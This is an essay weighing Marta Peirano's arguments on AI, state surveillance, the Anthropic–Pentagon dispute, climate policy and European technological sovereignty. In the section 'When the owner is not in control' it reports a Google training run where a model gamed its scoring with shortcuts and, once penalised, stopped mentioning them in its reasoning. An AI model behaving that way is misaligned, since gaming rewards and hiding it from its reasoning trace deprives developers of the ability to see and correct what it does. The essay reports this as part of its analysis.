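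She also asks why the government is building huge detention centres and new offices for a plan that should end once it has deported the people it said it would. Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in 2025, including $45 billion for detention. That spending is a fair reason to worry about what a later government might do with the buildings, but it doesn't show that anyone plans to put citizens in them.

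### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic had barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that fire without a human decision. Peirano says that the company won its contract in 2025, "when it was still the Biden administration", but Joe Biden left office that January. The Pentagon announced the contract in July, under Donald Trump, along with similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The same administration awarded the contract and then objected to the limits, whereas in Peirano's neater version a careful government accepts them and a reckless one rejects them.

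Barnes and Frenkel report that on 24 February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree to its demands. Peirano says the government threatened either to use a Cold War law to make the company cooperate or to declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to hostile states. She calls this extortion and points out that the threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is indispensable and the other that it is too dangerous to use.

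Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Treasury and others announced on 2 March that they were doing so, according to a timeline by Human Level. Ara (2026) puts the cancelled contracts at $200 million. The Pentagon made the risk label public on 5 March, according to Aguiar, a researcher at Spain's national research council. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while the cases continued.

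Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* presents the affair as an impossible choice for a company that wants both to grow and to put safety first. Peirano is more interested in the reversal of roles, with a company restraining a government. She sees an "improbable" opportunity for technology companies to agree among themselves not to join a government's war on its own citizens and those of other countries, but she isn't optimistic that they will take it. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon almost at once, "to no one's surprise", as she says, although it maintained that its contract contained the same two limits.

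Peirano's boomerang argument is a reason to criticize Anthropic more harshly than she does. Anthropic's promise to limit surveillance covers only Americans. If tools used on foreigners are always eventually used at home, that promise cannot protect even Americans for long.

### Who answers for a rented model?

Peirano uses the dispute to argue that companies selling AI to governments share responsibility for whatever those governments do with it. A government that buys a helicopter or a tank can take it wherever it likes, but a model like Claude is a service that runs on cloud servers, usually outside "the state's garage". She argues that the government therefore cannot use it to watch citizens or kill people unless the company knowingly takes part.

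The argument works well for an ordinary cloud service, where the company can see roughly what a customer is doing and cut it off, but less well for classified work. In court papers in March, Anthropic denied that it could switch Claude off or alter it once the military was running it. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026). He added that a human makes the final decision. Anthropic is still responsible for choosing to supply a customer whose work it could not inspect, and for the terms it set, but Peirano claims more than that when she says "deliberately".

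Open-weight models are the hard case because a government can download their trained parameters and run its own copy. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use. Meta's licence forbade this, but the company had no real control after publishing the model because it could not shut off copies running on other people's machines.

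Peirano could rightly reply that arms makers also bear some responsibility for their customers, but that responsibility depends on what a seller could foresee, regardless of where the servers are. Free software, the tradition she comes from, poses another difficulty because it gives everyone the right to run a program for any purpose, including war. A developer who wants to refuse the army has to keep some of the control that free software gives away.

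### Neutral machines and human errors

El hilo asked Peirano whether AI could be neutral. She answered that Google had spent twenty years training people to believe in neutral machines. She said people think the first result is the best answer, when "everything" on the first page is there because somebody paid. She added that people assume mistakes come from missing information, so a system trained on the whole internet seems unable to be wrong.

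Her claim about the first page is false. Google sells labelled advertisements, often at the top, but nobody can pay for a higher place among the ordinary results. Those results are not necessarily neutral, though. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in them, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. She also complains that sellers pay Amazon to appear above the product a customer asked for, which is close to what the FTC alleged when it sued the company in 2023.

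On bias, she argues that a model repeats patterns it learned from us, and that we are racist and sexist. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested something like this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave several language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgements about the speakers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty for them about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for speakers of standard American English. Training with human feedback had taught these models, which are now old, to avoid open racism but had not removed the hidden kind.

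The owners of AI models add their own biases. Musk accused Claude of being "woke", and one of the examples was that it defined "white pride" in one word as "racism" and "black pride" as "empowerment". Ara's columnist finds this example feeble. Peirano's account explains Claude's answers well enough, since white supremacists use "white pride" as a slogan. It does not explain why Grok, the model made by Musk's own company, began praising Hitler in July 2025. The words came from the past, but Grok produced them because its developers had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

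Peirano also says that a system like this will "never" bring us closer to the truth. The mathematics of 2026 shows that she is wrong. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. One was that the work needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The proof lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which makes little practical difference but disproves the assumption. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. A machine that could only repeat our errors would have repeated this assumption. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was also proved with the help of AI.

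Her warning still applies to the uses she cares about most. Agents who have a score indicating that someone probably lives at an address may find out that it was wrong only when they are inside the house, whereas mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

### When the owner is not in control

Peirano focuses her critique on who owns a technology and whom they use it on. Some AI researchers also fear systems that act against their owners' wishes. In 2023 prominent scientists and executives called for a pause in training the largest models, and later warned of a risk of human extinction. Peirano gives no opinion of either appeal in her interviews with Ramos and El hilo, though she may have given one in her regular column.

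A Google training run shows where her approach has difficulty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts that earned a good score without properly doing the task. The penalty also accidentally applied to the text in which the model reasons through a problem. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

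Peirano's questions about ownership still matter in this case, because Google decides how fast to train its models, how much to test them and whether to release them, and competition affects all these decisions. But no owner ordered this behaviour or gained from it, and a more public-spirited owner could have made the same mistake. Google had to investigate its own model to find out what it was doing, whereas the title of Peirano's 2019 book implies that the people who built the system know how it works.

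## Why does she call these problems political, and what does she propose?

In *Contra el futuro* Peirano argues against one of the oldest stories people tell, best known as Noah's ark, in which a technology saves them from an environmental disaster. According to Penguin Random House, she accepts that the story kept coming true while people were defeating wild animals, storms and disease. She thinks it is dangerous now because people wait for an invention when they already have ways to slow global warming. She told Pallarés (2022), in an interview for *La Marea*'s climate section, that she could have called the book "This is not a technical problem".

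Peirano's second claim, which connects it with her book on platforms, is that the great technologies of our time cannot help with the climate crisis because their makers designed them to manage people during it. She had already said this about the cloud in 2019, summing it up as "different goal, different design" in Taube and Woznicki's *Tackling Climate Change With Communal Technologies*.

Peirano is largely right that cutting emissions this decade is not a technical problem, because most of the cuts needed by 2030 can come from things already on sale, such as solar panels and electric cars. The cuts needed by 2050 depend more on new technology. In 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, estimated that almost half of them would have to come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. By 2023 it had lowered that estimate to about 35 per cent.

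Her claim about design fits a Facebook feed better than it fits computing in general. Since February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which belongs to its member states, has run an AI model alongside its traditional one. The AI model is up to 20 per cent better on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. This contradicts the idea that today's technologies can't help, but it is also what you would expect from "different goal, different design", since a public body built the model to predict storms.

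### Climate feudalism

The subtitle of Peirano's *Contra el futuro* is "citizen resistance in the face of climate feudalism". "Climate feudalism" means that resources and control become concentrated in a few hands as the climate crisis worsens.

Her most vivid example is space settlement. She told Pallarés that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are competing to get rid of humanity, not to save it. She says both men think the Earth has too many people, but Bezos has said he would like a trillion humans in the solar system, and Musk keeps warning that populations will collapse. She also argues that the settlements they promise would be gated communities for the rich and their servants, out of reach of the poor whom climate change has driven from their homes. She calls this "a future without a guillotine". Her better point is that people there would depend on whoever owned the technology for everything,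 including air.

In her 2022 working paper, Peirano imagines a similar arrangement in the physical world, with five companies running the economy, hospitals, schools, energy and waste. People ask whom you work for instead of where you live. This comes closer to feudalism in the ordinary sense, since people would get services and protection from a lord they couldn't vote out.

She also regards the hysterectomies reported among migrant women in American detention as a form of population control. Later in 2022, a Senate investigation found that a doctor treating women held in Georgia had performed excessive and often unnecessary gynaecological procedures, but it did not substantiate the allegation of mass hysterectomies.

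### Footprints, meat and water

Peirano says companies have turned guilt into shame, which keeps people quiet. Her example is the carbon footprint, which she calls a marketing campaign by BP. Anyone who criticises the oil company then has to explain why they drive a car, although, she says, "the only person without a carbon footprint is dead". BP did popularise the term in the 2000s, but it grew out of academic work on ecological footprints in the 1990s. People can use carbon footprints to compare a flight with a train journey without excusing BP.

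It is odd, then, that her favourite remedy is a change of diet. She says that giving up meat costs nothing, would have a monumental effect and would free land for plants that absorb carbon better than machines do. Poore and Nemecek's 2018 study of about 38,000 farms supports much of this. They estimated that food causes about a quarter of greenhouse gas emissions and that diets without animal products would halve food's emissions, cutting total emissions by about an eighth. Food production would also need 76 per cent less land, and plants growing back on the freed land could absorb about 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for a century.

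But livestock farmers would lose out from the change, and three quarters of emissions would still come from other sources. When Pallarés reminded her of the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism, Peirano answered that people should then stop calling the crisis insoluble and admit they don't think it worth solving. She compared this attitude to saying "if I have to stop eating bacon, I'd rather die".

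She says that we desperately need carbon-capture machines to work, but that they won't let us go on consuming as before. The figures support her, as the world's capture plants can handle roughly 50 million tonnes a year, while fossil fuels and industry emit about 38 billion. She is less convincing when she presents ocean acidification as a separate problem that capture leaves unsolved. Carbon dioxide causes both acidification and warming, so removing enough of it would help with both.

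Her example of a solution that worked is Cape Town, which came close to turning off its taps in 2018. Peirano credits a campaign that taught residents to manage water together, and she would like every home to have a smart meter that people could check as obsessively as investors check cryptocurrency prices. There is good evidence for the meters. In a trial at 105 Cape Town schools, Visser and colleagues (2021) found that schools used 15 to 26 per cent less water when staff and pupils were shown their usage. But the city also limited residents to 50 litres a day, raised prices steeply and fitted devices that cut the flow to heavy users, and farmers released water from their own dams.

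### The civil army

Peirano considers a "civil army" against climate change the book's most radical proposal. She thinks companies are too greedy and governments too incompetent to be trusted with the crisis, so scientists and organised citizens must cooperate. She takes the model from the American philosopher William James, who in 1910 proposed giving young people the discipline and comradeship of military service without the war. James wanted to enlist his army "against Nature", which fits awkwardly with Peirano's environmentalism.

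The Civilian Conservation Corps came closest to James's army. It employed about three million young American men between 1933 and 1942 and planted about three billion trees. It was also a government programme, in which the federal government paid the wages and army officers ran the camps.

When Ramos asked her for small acts of resistance, Peirano suggested leaving the phone behind, going out and talking to the neighbours. She argued that for twenty years technology has taken people's attention away from those around them and connected them with a community that exists only on a platform. Neighbours will face the same flood, she said, even if they differ in age and vote differently.

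Heatwaves provide some support for this. More than 700 people died in Chicago's July 1995 heatwave, and the sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two adjoining poor districts with similar numbers of old people living alone. In North Lawndale, where shops had closed and residents were afraid to go out, 40 people died per 100,000. In South Lawndale, which had busy streets, the rate was 4. The tenfold gap is hard to dismiss, although the districts differed in other ways too.

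The Valencia floods of October 2024 show the limits of what neighbours can do. Thousands of volunteers walked into the ruined towns with brooms and shovels, often before the authorities arrived. But no residents' association could have sent the phone alert, which the regional government issued after eight in the evening, when many of the more than 220 victims were already dead.

Reducing emissions depends even more on governments. Private citizens and farmers owned about 40 per cent of Germany's renewable capacity in 2019, which is probably the best result a civil army has had anywhere. They built it because a law passed in 2000 guaranteed them a price for their electricity.

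Peirano believes that neighbours need help from governments. She told Pallarés that the energy transition requires big government decisions, which can lose elections. As an example, she cited France's yellow vest protests, which followed when the government made driving more expensive without helping people who couldn't afford an electric car. In her working paper she asks for large public investment and hopes that neighbourhood groups will produce better politicians. In 2026 she told El hilo that the world needs no new technology for this, only "a political generation" equal to the task.

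In her view, local action comes first and better government grows out of it. She doesn't explain how a group that manages its building's water would get a coal plant closed. In 2022 she named Ada Colau, then mayor of Barcelona, as a brave politician. Colau lost office the following year.

### What data centres use and what software saves

Peirano's working paper warns at length about the cloud, but some of its figures are wrong. She writes that cloud computing produces 2 to 4 per cent of global emissions, but the study she cites covered all information technology, including phones, televisions and networks. She also writes that AI doubles computing's energy demand every two months, which would multiply it by 64 in a year. Data centres' electricity use actually grew by about 12 per cent a year in the five years to 2024.

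Data centres' electricity use is still growing fast. The IEA estimated in 2025 that they had used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and would use around 945 by 2030. The load is very uneven, and in Ireland data centres took 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024. For the European Union as a whole, Social Europe's *Europe's AI revolution runs on public infrastructure* puts their share of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 at around 10 per cent, in competition with housing, industry and electric transport.

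Peirano calls this growth incompatible with the EU's target of cutting emissions by 55 per cent between 1990 and 2030. In May 2025 the European Commission calculated that member states' plans would cut emissions by about 54 per cent, so "incompatible" is too strong. The EU also caps the total emissions of its power stations, so a new data centre mostly makes it more expensive for others to pollute.

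AI could also reduce emissions. The IEA put data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to between 300 and 500 million by 2035. It calculated that existing uses of AI, such as running grids, factories and buildings more efficiently, could save 1.4 billion tonnes in that year if they spread widely, but it saw no momentum towards this. Stern and colleagues (2025) estimate larger savings, of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Part of their saving comes from using AI to help develop better substitutes for meat and dairy, which would support a change that Peirano asks people to make through willpower.

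These are all scenarios, and measured savings are much smaller. In 2023 American Airlines pilots used Google's AI forecasts to avoid air where their planes would leave contrails, the white trails that trap heat. Over 70 test flights, they left 54 per cent less contrail and burned 2 per cent more fuel. Peirano's slogan fits this case well, because the tool exists but someone has to make airlines use it, and that is a political decision.

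Politicians have begun to treat the electricity that way. By the summer of 2026, according to Le Grand Continent, members of both parties in the US Congress had introduced more than ten bills in three months to study data centres or limit their expansion.

### Building AI as the internet was built

Peirano applies the same reasoning to AI. She told El hilo that AI models are too important to leave to the big American technology companies, and that their development began in universities and should continue there. She said Europe and the rest of the world could build AI collectively, as they built the internet, but a few people have instead turned it into an arms race that needs an impossible amount of resources. In 2022 she had already imagined universities developing automated systems with public money and data that citizens had agreed to share.

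Peirano's paper acknowledges that the internet began in 1969 as ARPANET, a network paid for by the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. She says the Defense Department lost interest, the telephone company AT&T declined to take the network over, and academics designed the one we use now. This is only partly right, because Vint Cerf of Stanford and Bob Kahn of ARPA designed the internet's basic protocols with ARPA's money, and the Defense Department made them a military standard and forced ARPANET's users to adopt them on 1 January 1983.

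Her analogy still holds despite the military money, but its lesson changes. The internet turned out well because a rich state funded it for years without asking for a profit and let researchers publish the design. Francesca Bria, an Italian economist who shared a stage with Peirano in 2023, draws that conclusion in Minerva's *La más artificial de las inteligencias* (2023). Bria wants a €100 billion European fund, financed at first by fines on technology companies, to buy stakes in companies that profit from public research. Peirano leans towards "a million small networks", some of which would switch on only in a disaster.

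Volunteers can build small networks. A group in Catalonia began building one, guifi.net, in 2004, and it has more than 35,000 nodes. ARPANET started with about a million dollars, and each university that joined brought its own computer. A language model is harder to divide up. Training a large one requires thousands of chips to exchange results after every step, so they usually sit in one place and somebody has to pay for all of them. Researchers have trained models across several continents over ordinary internet connections, but those models were much smaller than the ones the leading companies make.

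BLOOM is the closest thing so far to what Peirano describes. More than a thousand researchers built it and trained it on a French public supercomputer. They released it in July 2022, two years after OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model of about the same size, and four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Universities are part of the system too. Peirano's paper cites a *New Statesman* investigation that found Google had given at least €14 million to an internet research institute in Berlin, a third of its private funding.

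### A public model in numbers

Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is a fair test of the public route. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ in total. The Swiss team estimated that this would take 4,096 chips about 90 days, which is 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $22 million.

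For comparison, the research group Epoch AI has estimated what Musk's company xAI used to train Grok 4, one of the leading models of that summer:

| | Apertus 70B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Electricity | about 5 gigawatt-hours | about 310 gigawatt-hours |
| Cost of computing | about $22 million | about $490 million |

Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computation as Apertus and cost over 20 times as much. Apertus averaged 67.5 per cent on a set of general language tests, and Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was already a year old, averaged 67.3. Llama had scored below 50 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while Grok 4 scored about 88 per cent on the hardest part of that test. Spain's public model, ALIA, has 40 billion parameters, fewer than Apertus, and took about a third as much computation.

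The Swiss-funded team behind Apertus published its training data and methods as well as the model, and included more than a thousand languages, among them Romansh. Anyone can check what the model was trained on, and Peirano has always valued that openness in free software. But few people will use Apertus as their assistant for everything if a commercial one is far more capable.

More money would narrow the gap, but Europe would need a lot of it. The EU has planned €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask whether the centres will become sanctuaries of innovation or "cathedrals in the desert", and examine where they will be built and what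 kind of AI they will run.

Fundación Pablo Iglesias (2026), a foundation linked to Spain's Socialist party, proposes that Europe get round the problem by using public computers to build open, specialised models for health, schools, public administration and industry, instead of trying to match the Americans in scale. The weather model suggests this can work, and the proposal is probably the most realistic form of Peirano's idea.

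### Who can switch it off?

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a community or state to run its essential technology without depending on foreign companies. Peirano defines it in her paper as the right to enter, change, regulate and inspect. In 2019 she compared the cloud to an embassy, because it stands on a country's soil but that country's authorities can't enter.

Her main evidence is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that obliges American companies to hand over data they control, even when the servers are abroad. She exaggerates when she says this can happen without any justification, because the authorities need a warrant or another legal order. But in June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the United States without French consent.

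Access to AI can disappear too. In 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's model Fable. Grimm and a co-author, writing on the blog Silicon Continent, think the administration wanted to cut off everybody, Americans included, and used export controls because they were the easiest way. They argue that depending on American AI is no different in kind from depending on American software, which gave Europeans Gmail and Maps while Google made the money. But nobody had cut Europeans off from Maps. Although a newer version of Fable was on general release by November, a hospital that had built its work around the model would have had to stop that work or find a substitute in the meantime.

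In 2022 Peirano suggested that Europe could make Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple sell their European operations to a cooperative of local companies, much as Trump had ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell its American business. The TikTok sale was not completed until January 2026. Investors led by Oracle and others bought the business, and the Chinese owner kept almost a fifth.

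She also wrote that "we cannot regulate an infrastructure that is not ours", which events have partly disproved. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under one of the laws she discusses. That November, the same law led WhatsApp to start letting Europeans exchange messages with users of two small rival apps, as she had predicted.

But regulation is slow and open to pressure. According to *Tecnología, geopolítica y soberanía* (Fernández, 2026), the EU postponed its technological sovereignty package up to three times in early 2026, reportedly because of the United States. *El reto de la soberanía tecnológica* (Oliver Llorente, 2025) examines EuroStack, a plan for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure and services. In *Europa quiere soberania tecnologica… pero sigue alquilando su futuro*, Dans (2026) is sceptical because saying that Europe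 must stop being a digital colony is easier than achieving it, and Europe depends on the United States for nearly everything from chips to AI tools.

Cheap open-weight models help Peirano's case more than any of these plans do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the best American models of a few months earlier. The company said the final training run of R1's base model cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, salaries or the chips. The scenario *Europe 2031* describes how this tempted European politicians to believe they could beat the Americans by being smaller and cleverer.

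A university can adapt such a model to Catalan medical records, and no government can switch its copy off. However, DeepSeek is a private company that grew out of a hedge fund, and it did not publish its training data. Peirano told Taube and Woznicki that her religion was the GPL, a free software licence that requires anyone who distributes an improved version of a program to share it on the same terms. R1's licence has no such rule, so other companies can improve the model and keep the result to themselves. The best open-weight models of 2026 are still Chinese and a few months behind the leaders. A European university that uses them depends on their makers to keep publishing new ones.
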